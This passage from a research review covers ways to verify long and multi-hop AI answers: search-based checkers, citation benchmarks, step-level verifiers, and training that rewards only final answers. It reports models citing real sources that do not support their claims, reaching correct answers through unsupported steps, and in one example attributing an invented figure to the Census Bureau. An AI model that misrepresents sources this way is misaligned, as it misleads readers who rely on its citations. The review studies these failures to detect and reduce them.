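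If a second search recovered half of the missing documents, the chance of finding each document would rise to 95% and the chance of finding all four to about 81%. But the program must detect that something is missing before it can search again.

### Snippets and full documents

SAFE (2024) and VeriScore check claims against the titles and short page extracts in search results. An extract is often enough to check a simple fact, such as that Spielberg directed *Jaws*, because many pages state it in one sentence.

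It is much less useful for a claim like the one in the *Jaws* paragraph, that Spielberg suggested the shark with music because the mechanical sharks kept breaking down. One extract might describe the breakdowns and another might praise the music. Neither would establish that the breakdowns led to the use of music, but a verifier given both might still accept the claim. To settle it, the program would need a longer account of how the crew made the film.

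Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, describe two errors that a check can make when it reads only extracts from a page. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deeper in the page, perhaps in a table or footnote, or accept a false claim because an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm it. The researchers expect the problem to be worst for specialised claims that depend on exact definitions or details.

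Their own judge can open web pages and PDFs. For each claim, a language model plans a search, retrieves five candidate sources and decides whether the evidence is enough. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times. At each step the program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF and cuts the text into blocks. An embedding model, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, then selects the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words in total. If the judge still can't decide, another language model with its own web search takes over.

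Checks can be less accurate when they read only selected passages of a source instead of the full text. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *DEER*, a test for "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. Their verifier, GPT-5-mini, judged claims from such reports against the sources the reports cited. When it judged up to 20 claims about the same source together, its F1 score was 91.6 out of 100 with the full text and 87.3 with selected passages. With groups of 10, the scores were 90.9 and 83.1.

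Han and colleagues used the selected passages anyway, because doing so cut the cost from about $3.50 to $0.95 per thousand. That may be sensible for comparing systems over many reports, but someone checking a single medical report would probably prefer to pay for the full text.

### Missing evidence is different from a false claim

When a search fails, the right verdict is "no evidence found", since the claim may still be true. FEVER has a separate label for this case, but many later tests don't. Seo and colleagues, for example, merged "contradictory" and "not attributable" into one label so that they could score all their datasets the same way. This works for comparing verifiers on a fixed document, but in a check that also has to search for evidence, the merged label covers both false claims and true claims whose evidence the search missed.

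The difference matters a great deal for long answers because, as Song and colleagues found, search results often neither confirm nor refute the answers' claims. A check that counted all of these claims as errors would make the answers look far worse than the evidence justified.

Joren and colleagues (2024) offer a useful test in *Sufficient Context*. They call retrieved text sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a program can apply it before it knows whether the system's answer is right. It also separates evidence that is merely on the topic from evidence that can decide the question, as the Cincinnati example shows:

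| Retrieved passages | Sufficient? | Verdict on "Cincinnati" |
|---|---|---|
| An article naming Spielberg as the director of *Jaws* | No | No evidence found |
| The same article, and a page on Szwarc's birth in Paris | No | No evidence found |
| The same article, and a page on Spielberg's birth in Cincinnati | Yes | Supported |
| An old news item naming Dick Richards as the director, and a page giving Richards a different birthplace | Yes | Contradicted |

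The second row is the one most likely to mislead a weak verifier. It contains a director, a birthplace and a city other than Cincinnati, so it may look like a contradiction, but the birthplace belongs to the wrong director. In the last row, the text is sufficient and the verdict follows from it, but the verdict is wrong because the news item is out of date. As with short answers, documents can be sufficient to decide a question without being correct.

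When a claim needs only one document, a relevant document is usually also sufficient, so a check developed on short answers can work without testing for sufficiency. A multi-hop claim can have several relevant documents and still lack the one that connects them. A check needs to detect this gap so that it can search again or report the claim as undecided.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

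Many long answers cite sources, which should make the search easier because the program can go straight to them. The check must then establish both that each source exists and that it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction.

They wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Experts in each field reviewed them. Half of the research questions come from papers with over 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30, because models tend to know less about obscure papers. The system under test answers each opening question and then two follow-ups, which another language model writes after reading the conversation. Outside programming, the instructions require the system to cite a source for each factual claim.

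A claim fails on its reference if the judge can't find the source or if the citation details don't match it. It fails on its content if the source doesn't fully support what the answer attributes to it. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. In an example from Fan and colleagues, an answer cites the right paper for SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's developers required answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails on its content, though a program that only looked up the title would pass it.

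The models date from August to December 2025, so they are roughly a year old. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. GPT-5.2 ran in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

| Questions | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
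| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine and had mixed effects elsewhere. The average should be read with care because it combines two measures. The programming figure counts responses with at least one error, while the others count individual claims. The judge is also strict. Under the instructions for legal cases, a reference fails if the year or page number is wrong, and a claim fails on content if the source supports only part of it.

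For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each kind of failure occurred. Subtracting the reference failures from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misrepresent it:

| Share of claims about research | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
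| Reference failure | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Real source, unsupported content (by subtraction) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing sources that don't exist. Claude Opus 4.5 also misrepresented real sources about half as often. For GPT-5.2, the share of all claims that misrepresented a real source hardly changed, but more of its sources were real, so the failure rate among claims with a real source fell from about 66% to 49%.

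A check that only confirms the cited source exists would therefore miss most of the errors. In the research answers that the models wrote with search, it would catch about 12% of GPT-5.2's failed claims and 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's. To catch the rest, a program has to open the source and compare it with the claim.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the models themselves often skip this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT retrieved more research papers, so part of the difference between the two may come from how easily each could read its sources.

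The benchmark measures whether a reader could rely on an answer's citations, so these rates are not the share of false statements. A claim can be true even though the cited source doesn't support it, just as a correct answer about *Jaws* can come with a link to the wrong film. This measure is close to faithfulness as defined earlier, except that the system writing the answer also chooses the documents.

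To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled over 120 claims from ten research answers. This took around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues then compared several judges with the labels that the students agreed on:

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source is right | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
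| SAFE (2024) with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three judges identify sources about as well as people do but are worse at deciding whether the source supports the claim. The result is consistent with the argument for reading full documents, but it is weak evidence because the 6-point gap between SAFE (2024) and the new judge amounts to roughly seven of about 120 claims. The new judge also disagrees with the students on about one claim in eight, so the hallucination rates could be several points off if its mistakes are mostly in the same direction.

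### Sentences without a citation

Fan and colleagues extract only claims that the answer ties to a source. But writers and AI systems don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a check that skips every sentence without one may ignore a large part of a report.

Han and colleagues' *DEER* consists of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. Their program extracts claims from the whole report and sorts them into six types. Type A claims have a citation in the same sentence. Type B claims have none but rely on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph, and type C claims rely on a source from a previous paragraph. The program checks these three types. The other three are remarks about the report's structure, the report's own conclusions, and anything else with no source to check.

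To find the missing citations, a language model identifies the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on for its meaning. The sentence then inherits their citations. In symbols, if C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences on which s depends, the sources to check are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ all C(k) for k in R(s).

Han and colleagues give a short example about solar panels:

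| Sentence, in brief | Type | Source to check |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-junction cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories [1]. | A | 1 |
| The increase comes from layers of different semiconductors. | B | 1, from the sentence before |
| The higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. | C | 1, from the previous paragraph |
| The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. | F | None |

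An inherited citation is only a candidate, and the verifier still has to confirm that the source supports the claim. A wrong link can therefore make a claim count as supported only if the linked source happens to support it. Han and colleagues describe the method as robust to wrong links for this reason.

This protects against false approval but not against false alarms. If the model links a true sentence to the wrong source, the verifier will mark it "not supported", even though the right source is in the report. The sentence about land use raises another difficulty. If Source 1 reports the efficiency but never mentions land, the sentence is an inference from the source. A strict verifier would reject it, while a reader using common sense might accept it.

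The last sentence never reaches the verifier because the report gives no source for it. A web search might well show whether solar panels survive a Category 4 hurricane, but the method only checks how well a report uses its sources. It would need another search to check claims that have no source.

The earlier stages also make mistakes. In the version that Han and colleagues adopted, GPT-5-mini extracts claims that cover about 91% of those that experts had marked. Its F1 score is 79 for separating claims to check from claims to skip, but only 68 for telling all six types apart. The lower score is less of a problem because it also counts errors that don't affect whether the program checks a claim, such as confusing types B and C. Treating a type B claim as type F is more serious because the program then skips it.

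### Judging evidence from several documents

Seo and colleagues tested verifiers in the favourable case where the search has found every document needed. They gave the verifiers each statement together with the text to judge it against.

Eleven of the 14 datasets come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements from summaries, answers with citations and similar texts. A twelfth, SciFact, contains scientific claims. The last two, HoVer and CoverBench, require more reasoning. CoverBench draws on nine datasets of complex claims, some of which involve financial tables or structured data.

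The study compared 12 general language models with MiniCheck, the 7-billion-parameter model trained as a verifier. It tested the general models with instructions alone and again with nine worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The examples raised nearly all of their scores. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, did best overall, scoring 85.4 without examples and 88.7 with them. MiniCheck scored 81.2.

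The gap between the two is small on the simpler material and much larger on the complex material. Seo and colleagues report two different sets of macro F1 scores for this comparison, both on the cleaned data:

| Material | MiniCheck, main text | Few-shot o1, main text | MiniCheck, appendix | Few-shot o1, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| CoverBench | 59.3 | 75.1 | 60.0 | 78.5 |
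| HoVer | 74.9 | 85.3 | 76.8 | 87.9 |

The appendix figures are probably the right ones, because weighting them by dataset size gives the overall scores of 81.2 and 88.7, while the main-text figures give lower totals. In both sets of figures, MiniCheck trails by 3 or 4 points on AggreFact, 10 or 11 on HoVer, and 16 to 19 on CoverBench. Guessing would score about 50 on a set with equal numbers of each label, and MiniCheck does little better than that on CoverBench.

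A verifier can thus score nearly as well as the best model on ordinary claims but fall far behind it on claims that require several facts. The HoVer result fits Zheng and Lee's finding that MiniCheck does worse as claims need more hops.

Length alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. Two of the AggreFact datasets, ExpertQA and LFQA, take their statements from long answers. MiniCheck scored 78.8 on ExpertQA and 93.3 on LFQA, while few-shot o1 scored 79.4 and 95.5. Each dataset has only about 90 examples after cleaning, so small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that a verifier built for simple claims can handle statements from long answers if someone has already found the right passage and the statement doesn't combine many facts.

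HoVer is a better test than CoverBench of whether a verifier can join facts from separate documents. A low score on CoverBench can also come from trouble with formats, since a verifier that can't read a financial table will fail even when all the evidence is in one place. Nine few-shot examples raised o1's score on AggreFact and HoVer but lowered it on CoverBench, from 81.9 to 78.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that nine examples can't cover CoverBench's many formats.

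Large models also make mistakes. While reviewing their data, Seo and colleagues found 68 examples on which a language model had clearly reached the wrong verdict. The model had overlooked a detail of the statement in 47% of them and misread the evidence in 37%. The rest were overgeneralisations and mistakes with numbers. Overlooking a detail is especially serious for a multi-hop claim, because one wrong detail among several true ones makes the claim false.

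### How far to trust the labels

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, together about 16% of the total, and the ranking of verifiers changed. How reliable the new ranking is depends partly on how they found these examples.

Four language models judged every example. The team kept the ones where at least one model disagreed with the original label, then had three language-model judges assess the reasoning for the disagreement. The 344 examples that all three judges approved went to human review. Five of the researchers reviewed them, two per example, at about four minutes each. The two reviewers at first agreed on only 52.4% of examples, so the team rechecked disagreements that might have been slips.

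The ambiguous examples show how hard it can be to say what a document supports:

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or indirect context | 37.7% | The statement gives a full name, but the document gives only part of it. |
| Wording | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning. |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The reader must know that H₂O is water. |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000. |
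| Other | 2.5% | |

Missing context and background knowledge are likely to matter more when evidence comes from several documents. One article may use a full name, another a surname and a third a nickname, and the verifier has to decide whether they refer to the same person. In one example, a football report mentions both "United" and the "Red Devils". A model took both to mean Manchester United, but a reader who didn't know the nickname would find no support for that in the text.

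Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original datasets, which could contain a larger or smaller share of bad examples. Before the count, a language model had removed many unclear statements, and the team had chosen examples to balance the labels. Nobody inspected the examples that the models hadn't flagged, so some errors probably remain.

The new ranking may also favour o1 over MiniCheck. Reviewers saw an example only if a language model had disagreed with its label, so every corrected label matches a verdict that a language model had already given. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that flagged examples, but other large models, such as o1, may make similar judgements. This bias would not easily explain why the gap is so much wider on HoVer and CoverBench than on AggreFact, because that difference existed before the labels were corrected. On the original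 labels, MiniCheck was 3 points behind few-shot o1 on AggreFact, 10 behind on HoVer and 16 behind on CoverBench, according to the appendix.

Judgments from stronger models still need to be treated with care. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 among its judges. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement scores range from 0.67 to 0.76 across nine test settings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma 2, a much smaller and older model, scores as low as 0.38. Claude Opus 4.7 is clearly better, but its score still depends on how the test is set up.

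### Training a small verifier to combine facts

Large models are expensive to run on every claim in every answer, especially when developers use the verdicts to train another model. Seo and colleagues therefore tried to teach a small model the skill that MiniCheck lacked.

Each training example comes from a chain of facts in Wikipedia. A language model takes a fact from one article, such as "computers can execute programs". It generates a question about that fact, "What is a computer program?", and answers it from another article. Repeating this produces a list of connected facts, each with its supporting documents. The model then writes a statement that combines the facts.

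To create unsupported statements, the team either changed a detail or removed some of the documents. Removing a document leaves evidence that is relevant but insufficient, the situation described earlier. A verifier trained on such examples should learn not to mark a statement as supported when a needed piece of evidence is missing.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 57,000 examples from ANLI, a general collection of text pairs for testing entailment. They then trained another copy on the same data plus 25,200 of the new multi-hop examples, and called the result ClearCheck. The scores below come from the main text:

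| Material | ANLI only | ClearCheck | Few-shot o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 80.8 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| SciFact | 86.5 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| CoverBench | 58.5 | 66.0 | 75.1 |
| HoVer | 75.6 | 81.0 | 85.3 |

Training on the new examples raised the model's score by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on HoVer, and barely changed its scores on the simpler datasets. (Seo and colleagues describe the CoverBench gain as 12.8%, which is relative to the starting score.) The model's size was therefore only part of the problem. It had also been trained on simple claims that didn't require combining facts.

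ClearCheck can give its verdict directly or write out its reasoning first, and its overall score was 83.8 both ways. Written reasoning makes it easier for a person to find a mistake, but here it didn't make the verdicts more accurate.

The HoVer gain may overstate how well ClearCheck would do on other material, because both HoVer and the new training examples come from Wikipedia. The CoverBench gain is more encouraging because CoverBench covers different formats, although 66.0 is still a low score. Both tests also supplied the evidence, whereas in a full check the verifier would have to work with whatever the search found, including pages about the wrong director.

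## Checking the steps of a multi-hop answer

Suppose a system answers the question "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" with "The director of *Jaws* was George Lucas, who was born in Cincinnati." A check of only the final answer would pass this, because the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati. But Lucas didn't direct the film, and he was born in Modesto, California.

The errors don't affect a reader who only wants the city, but a reader who believes the explanation learns two false claims. A system that reached Cincinnati through George Lucas also got the right answer by luck, so its next answer of this kind may well be wrong.

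### Three questions about each step

Splitting the answer into claims, as we would a long answer, would expose both errors about Lucas. But the steps of an argument also have to fit together. The three chains below all end with the right city, but each has a different fault.

| Written chain | Fault |
|---|---|
| George Lucas directed *Jaws*. Lucas was born in Cincinnati. So the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati. | The evidence contradicts the two facts, although the conclusion follows from them. |
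| Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. Spielberg spent part of his childhood in Arizona. So the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati. | The evidence supports both facts, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. |
| Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. John Williams wrote its music. Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. So the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati. | Every step is true and the conclusion follows, but nobody needs the step about the music. |

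So a verifier can check whether the evidence supports a step, whether the step follows from earlier ones, and whether the answer needs it. A claim-by-claim check tests only for support, so it would pass the chain about Arizona, where each sentence is true on its own. To find the gap, the verifier has to compare the conclusion with the steps before it instead of searching for evidence of the conclusion itself.

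Models sometimes fail to combine facts they know. In *Omanic* (2026), a study of multi-hop reasoning, models asked directly for the final answer got only about 60% of the full questions right even when they had answered every component question correctly. Writing out the steps helped less when models got more of the component questions wrong, and it didn't help at all when they got three wrong.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, an early benchmark for verifiers of such chains. A language model answered questions from memory and wrote out its steps, and the researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages for each chain. Human annotators labelled the steps for relevance, support in the evidence and logical correctness, which correspond to the three questions above. Developers can test a verifier by comparing its output on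 the same steps with these labels.

Because the evidence in REVEAL came from a search after the fact, an "unsupported" step may be one for which the search failed.

### Right answers with unsupported steps

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) removed this ambiguity by giving the model all the documents at the start and telling it to use nothing else. They call a step faithful if the documents directly support every claim in it or if it follows logically from them. This definition puts support and logic under one label and leaves out whether the step is needed.

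Ten models wrote about 160,000 chains with 640,000 steps to answer questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from entrance and civil service exams. A language model filtered out exam questions that ask about hypothetical facts outside the passage, such as what would weaken the argument. This removed 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA.

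Pham and colleagues had one model describe in its own words what was wrong with each faulty step, and derived their error types from its more than 30,000 descriptions. A program grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types. They arrived at the same eight when they repeated the process with a model from another family.

| Questions | Type of error | Example from the data |
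|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Groundedness violation | No document says where a film director died. The model picks Rome, partly because a document mentions an embassy there. |
| Multi-hop | Contradiction | The model names the Russians as winners of the Battle of Borodino, though the document names the French. |
| Multi-hop | Confusion | The model gives a Dutch word as the Finnish term for a type of college. |
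| Multi-hop | Evidence neglect | The model finds no date for the Circus Maximus, though a document gives one. |
| Logic | Reversed reasoning | The passage makes unity a condition of political influence. The model makes inability to unite the condition. |
| Logic | Wrong argument reading | The model takes Napoleon for a member of the alliance that fought him. |
| Logic | Rule violation | The model sends a traveller to Canada, which the passage rules out. |
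| Logic | Overreaching claim | "Almost all" becomes "every". |

Three language models then judged whether each step was faithful, and all three agreed on 79.2% of steps. To make a hard test, Pham and colleagues picked chains on which the models disagreed. Pairs of human annotators labelled the 2,044 steps in 437 such chains, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

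| Dataset | Unfaithful steps in the test set |
|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 49.0% |
| MuSiQue | 44.0% |
| ReClor | 30.8% |
| LogiQA | 29.4% |

Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (51.6% for the multi-hop questions and 47.3% for the logic questions). A perfect check of the final answer would therefore pass about half of these chains.

These figures don't estimate the usual rates, because the test set leaves out chains that all three judges found clean and chains that all three found faulty in the same way. The usual share of unfaithful steps could be quite different, and so could the share of faulty chains that reach a correct answer.

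An unfaithful step can also be true. In one published case, the question asks for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is headquartered. The model wrote that the club IF Brommapojkarna is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly concluded that the airport is Stockholm Arlanda. The annotators marked the step unfaithful because no document mentions Bromma's location. But the fact is true, and a web search would have confirmed it. One of the passages also calls another club a "Stockholm rival", from which a lenient reader might conclude that both clubs are in Stockholm. Groundedness violations like this one make up 46.2% of the errors on the multi-hop questions. The category also covers plain invention, so the 49.5% includes both chains that a reader would want to reject and chains that only broke the instructions.

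In some of the others, the model corrected itself. In a question about fraud, a seller knows very little about the condition of a bicycle and tells the buyer that it is sound. In its first step, the model treated this as fraud under a rule that applies only to sellers who know of a defect. It noticed the gap in the next step, and its final answer was correct.

Finding the unfaithful steps is also hard for current models. Each verifier below received the documents, the whole chain and the list of error types. The middle column shows its F1 score for separating faithful from unfaithful steps, and the last column shows its macro F1 for identifying the type of error.

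| Verifier | Faithful or not | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 8B after training on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

The small model gained more than 20 points from training on about 6,900 chains that the language-model judges had labelled. Seo and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a small verifier on multi-hop examples. The gap between Gemini and Gemma may be smaller than it looks, because the judges whose disagreements defined the test came from the Gemma and Qwen families. When two judges disagreed about a step, at least one was wrong, so the test contains disproportionately many steps that those families find difficult.

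The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Removing the list of error types lowered Gemma's score from 77.5 to 68.8 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 74.6 to 68.7. A verifier that checks an answer while it is still being written can't see the later steps. Judging one step at a time without those steps lowered Gemma's score to 67.3 but slightly raised the Qwen model's.

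### Checking each step before the model writes the next

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, describe such a verifier. (SAFE (2026) has nothing to do with SAFE (2024), the search-based checker of long answers.) Each step has to express a single relation between two things, such as (*Jaws*, director, Steven Spielberg), so that the verifier has one thing to look up. The procedure is a loop between two models:

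1. The generator, which is the model answering the question, reads the question and ten passages and writes one step.
2. The verifier reads the question, the passages and all the steps so far. It returns a verdict on the newest step, a diagnosis of what is wrong, and guidance on what to do next.
3. If the step is valid, it joins the chain and the generator writes another.
4. If the step is invalid, the generator rewrites it with the help of the feedback, with a limit of three retries.
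5. The loop ends when the generator gives a final answer or reaches ten steps.

On the *Jaws* question, a first step that names George Lucas as the director would fail a check against a passage that names Spielberg. The generator would be told to use the director named in the passage and would then look up Spielberg's birthplace, whereas a check of the finished answer could only flag the mistake.

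The verifier chooses among ten types of error, and they map closely onto the questions about need, support and logic:

| Question | Errors |
|---|---|
| Is the step needed? | It continues after the chain has reached the answer, does no real work, goes off topic, or repeats an earlier step. |
| Does the evidence support it? | It uses something absent from the passages, skips a necessary link, overlooks an available fact, or contradicts a passage. |
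| Does it follow? | It infers a relation that the earlier steps don't establish. |
| Is the final answer right? | It gives an answer that the chain doesn't lead to. |

A skipped link is the error that a claim-by-claim check would be least likely to find. One test question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The generator's first step gave Chester Withey's date of death, which was correct and stated in a passage. The verifier rejected the step because nothing had yet established that Withey directed either film. When the generator checked its own work instead, it accepted the step and eventually answered with Withey's name instead of a film.

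Kwon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on about 11,500 examples. A larger model had made most of these by inserting errors into valid chains. The researchers had first removed questions for which their program could find no supported path to the answer, between 3% and 14% of each dataset. Some of the removed questions were clearly faulty. For example, the passages for one question describe the director of the film *3000 Nights* as Palestinian, but the answer key lists "Lebanon".

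The filter also removed good questions, which Kwon and colleagues call false positives. One asks which of two films has the older director, and the passages name both directors and give their birth dates (1930 and 1946). Because these mistakes were made on questions, they don't show how often the verifier wrongly flags individual steps. Three of the removed questions look ordinary, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign that the filter isn't simply removing difficult ones, but three examples are too few to settle that.

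They tested five small and medium-sized generators on 3,000 questions that had passed the filter. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers:

| Dataset | No check | Generator checks itself | SAFE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.8 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| HotpotQA | 85.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| MuSiQue | 63.9 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

A separate verifier helped on every dataset, while self-checking lowered accuracy slightly on average. In the worst published example, a question required the 1900 population of Tucson, Arizona's second-largest city. When the generator checked its own work, it switched the target to Phoenix, found no figure in the passages and recommended external sources. It then gave a figure for Phoenix and attributed it to the Census Bureau.

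It is less clear how much of the gain comes from catching errors. The guidance tells the generator what to do next, even after a valid step, and the verifier was trained on questions from these same datasets. With the verifier, all five generators end up between 84% and 86%, although they start anywhere from 67% to 81%, as one would expect if the verifier were doing a good part of the reasoning. But telling a generator that a step is wrong, and why, does help by itself. When Kwon and colleagues ran three of the generators with only this diagnosis and no guidance, they still got between half and two-thirds of the improvement.

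The benefit may shrink with better generators. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, on 300 questions each. These gains amount to nine and ten questions and could be partly luck.

About 64% of the verifier's flags were for steps that were redundant, off topic or otherwise unnecessary, so the number of flags isn't a count of false statements. Unnecessary steps do little harm to a reader, and the main reason to remove them is that they can cause the generator to make mistakes.

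In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one of the passages each question needed and trained the verifier to recognise missing evidence and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. A verifier trained this way can detect the gaps that a multi-hop search leaves, at least when only one passage is missing and the collection certainly contains it.

### What happens when training rewards only the final answer

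Developers often improve a model by having it answer many questions and rewarding the good answers. If they check only the final answer, they reward the chain through George Lucas as much as the chain through Spielberg.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works as follows. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response gets a reward r, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program compares each reward with the others in the group:

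advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes every part of a response with a positive advantage more likely, including any false statements along the way.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured whether models retain these false statements. They trained six open models on two sets of questions, one about stories that the models had first studied (QuALITY) and one of general trivia (TriviaQA). From responses with correct final answers, they extracted false statements in the reasoning. They turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options included the false statement. In the *Jaws* case, this might be "Who directed *Jaws*?" with George Lucas among the options. They put the questions to copies of the model saved at different points in training and computed, for each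 false statement,

memorisation = average recall after the model produced it − recall just before.

Recall, which here means how often the model picks the false statement, rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, which earned no reward, it rose by 0.17 points.

Reasoning models often propose something, notice that it is wrong and correct themselves, as in the bicycle example. On the trivia questions, the models memorised the false statements they had retracted about as strongly as the ones they had let stand. A checker that considers the whole chain might not penalise a retracted error, but the training method still rewards the words that state it.

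The effect was strongest on hard questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the formula above may explain why. A right response has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only right one of eight, but about 0.38 if seven of the eight are right. Training therefore reinforces the only right response to a hard question, including any false steps in it, about seven times as strongly as each right response to an easy one.

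The models also became less likely to reject the false statements after training had rewarded them. When "None of the above" was an option, they chose it 7.23 points less often.

Picking an option from a list is easier than producing the falsehood unprompted, so these figures don't measure how often the models would repeat it to a user. However, Atmakuru and Goyal found that the probability of the false statement, given the original question, jumped right after the update that rewarded it. A weakness of the comparison group is that its statements earned no reward and also came from questions the models never trained on. False statements from wrong answers to the same training questions would have isolated the effect of the reward better.

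Both datasets also test recall from memory. A model that answers from retrieved documents can read the facts it needs, so it may invent fewer facts for the training to reinforce. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on where the facts come from.

### Whether rewarding faithful steps costs accuracy

The obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well as the final answer. *FaithRL* (2026) proposes a reward that penalises only the invalid steps when the final answer is wrong. However, a model trained to justify every step may get fewer answers right, because it loses shortcuts that happened to work.

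Pham and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen3. One version of each model trained on a reward for the answer alone. Another also earned a reward equal to the share of its steps that a small trained verifier judged faithful. The table gives the resulting faithfulness scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
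| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

With the answer reward alone, two of the three models became less faithful as their answers improved. Adding the step reward raised faithfulness at every model size and improved answer scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points over the answer reward alone. The faithfulness judge was Qwen3.5-27B, which had also helped label the training data for the small verifier, so the models may have partly learned to produce output that this judge scores highly. A second judge, from the Gemma family, gave similar results.

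*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a method in which the model writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer in separate fields. A program rewards the correct format, the right documents and an answer that matches the reference. A language-model judge makes four yes-or-no checks: whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether the answer follows. The share of checks passed becomes a further reward.

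On MuSiQue, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that matched the reference rose from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of its chains that the judge found faithful overall rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. In a separate run without the judge's reward, Liu and colleagues still saw most of this improvement, with 51.5% of answers matching and 82.0% of chains found faithful.

The cleanest comparison uses a simpler version in which the model writes only its reasoning and an answer. Without the judge, the training then rewards nothing except the final answer and the format. Each cell gives the percentage of matching answers, followed by the percentage of faithful chains:

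| Dataset | Before training | Answer and format rewards | Judge's reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.4 / 76.5 | 46.2 / 81.7 | 48.0 / 83.2 |
| HotpotQA | 60.1 / 93.7 | 60.9 / 93.0 | 62.6 / 95.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 60.8 / 86.7 | 73.6 / 91.3 | 75.6 / 92.9 |

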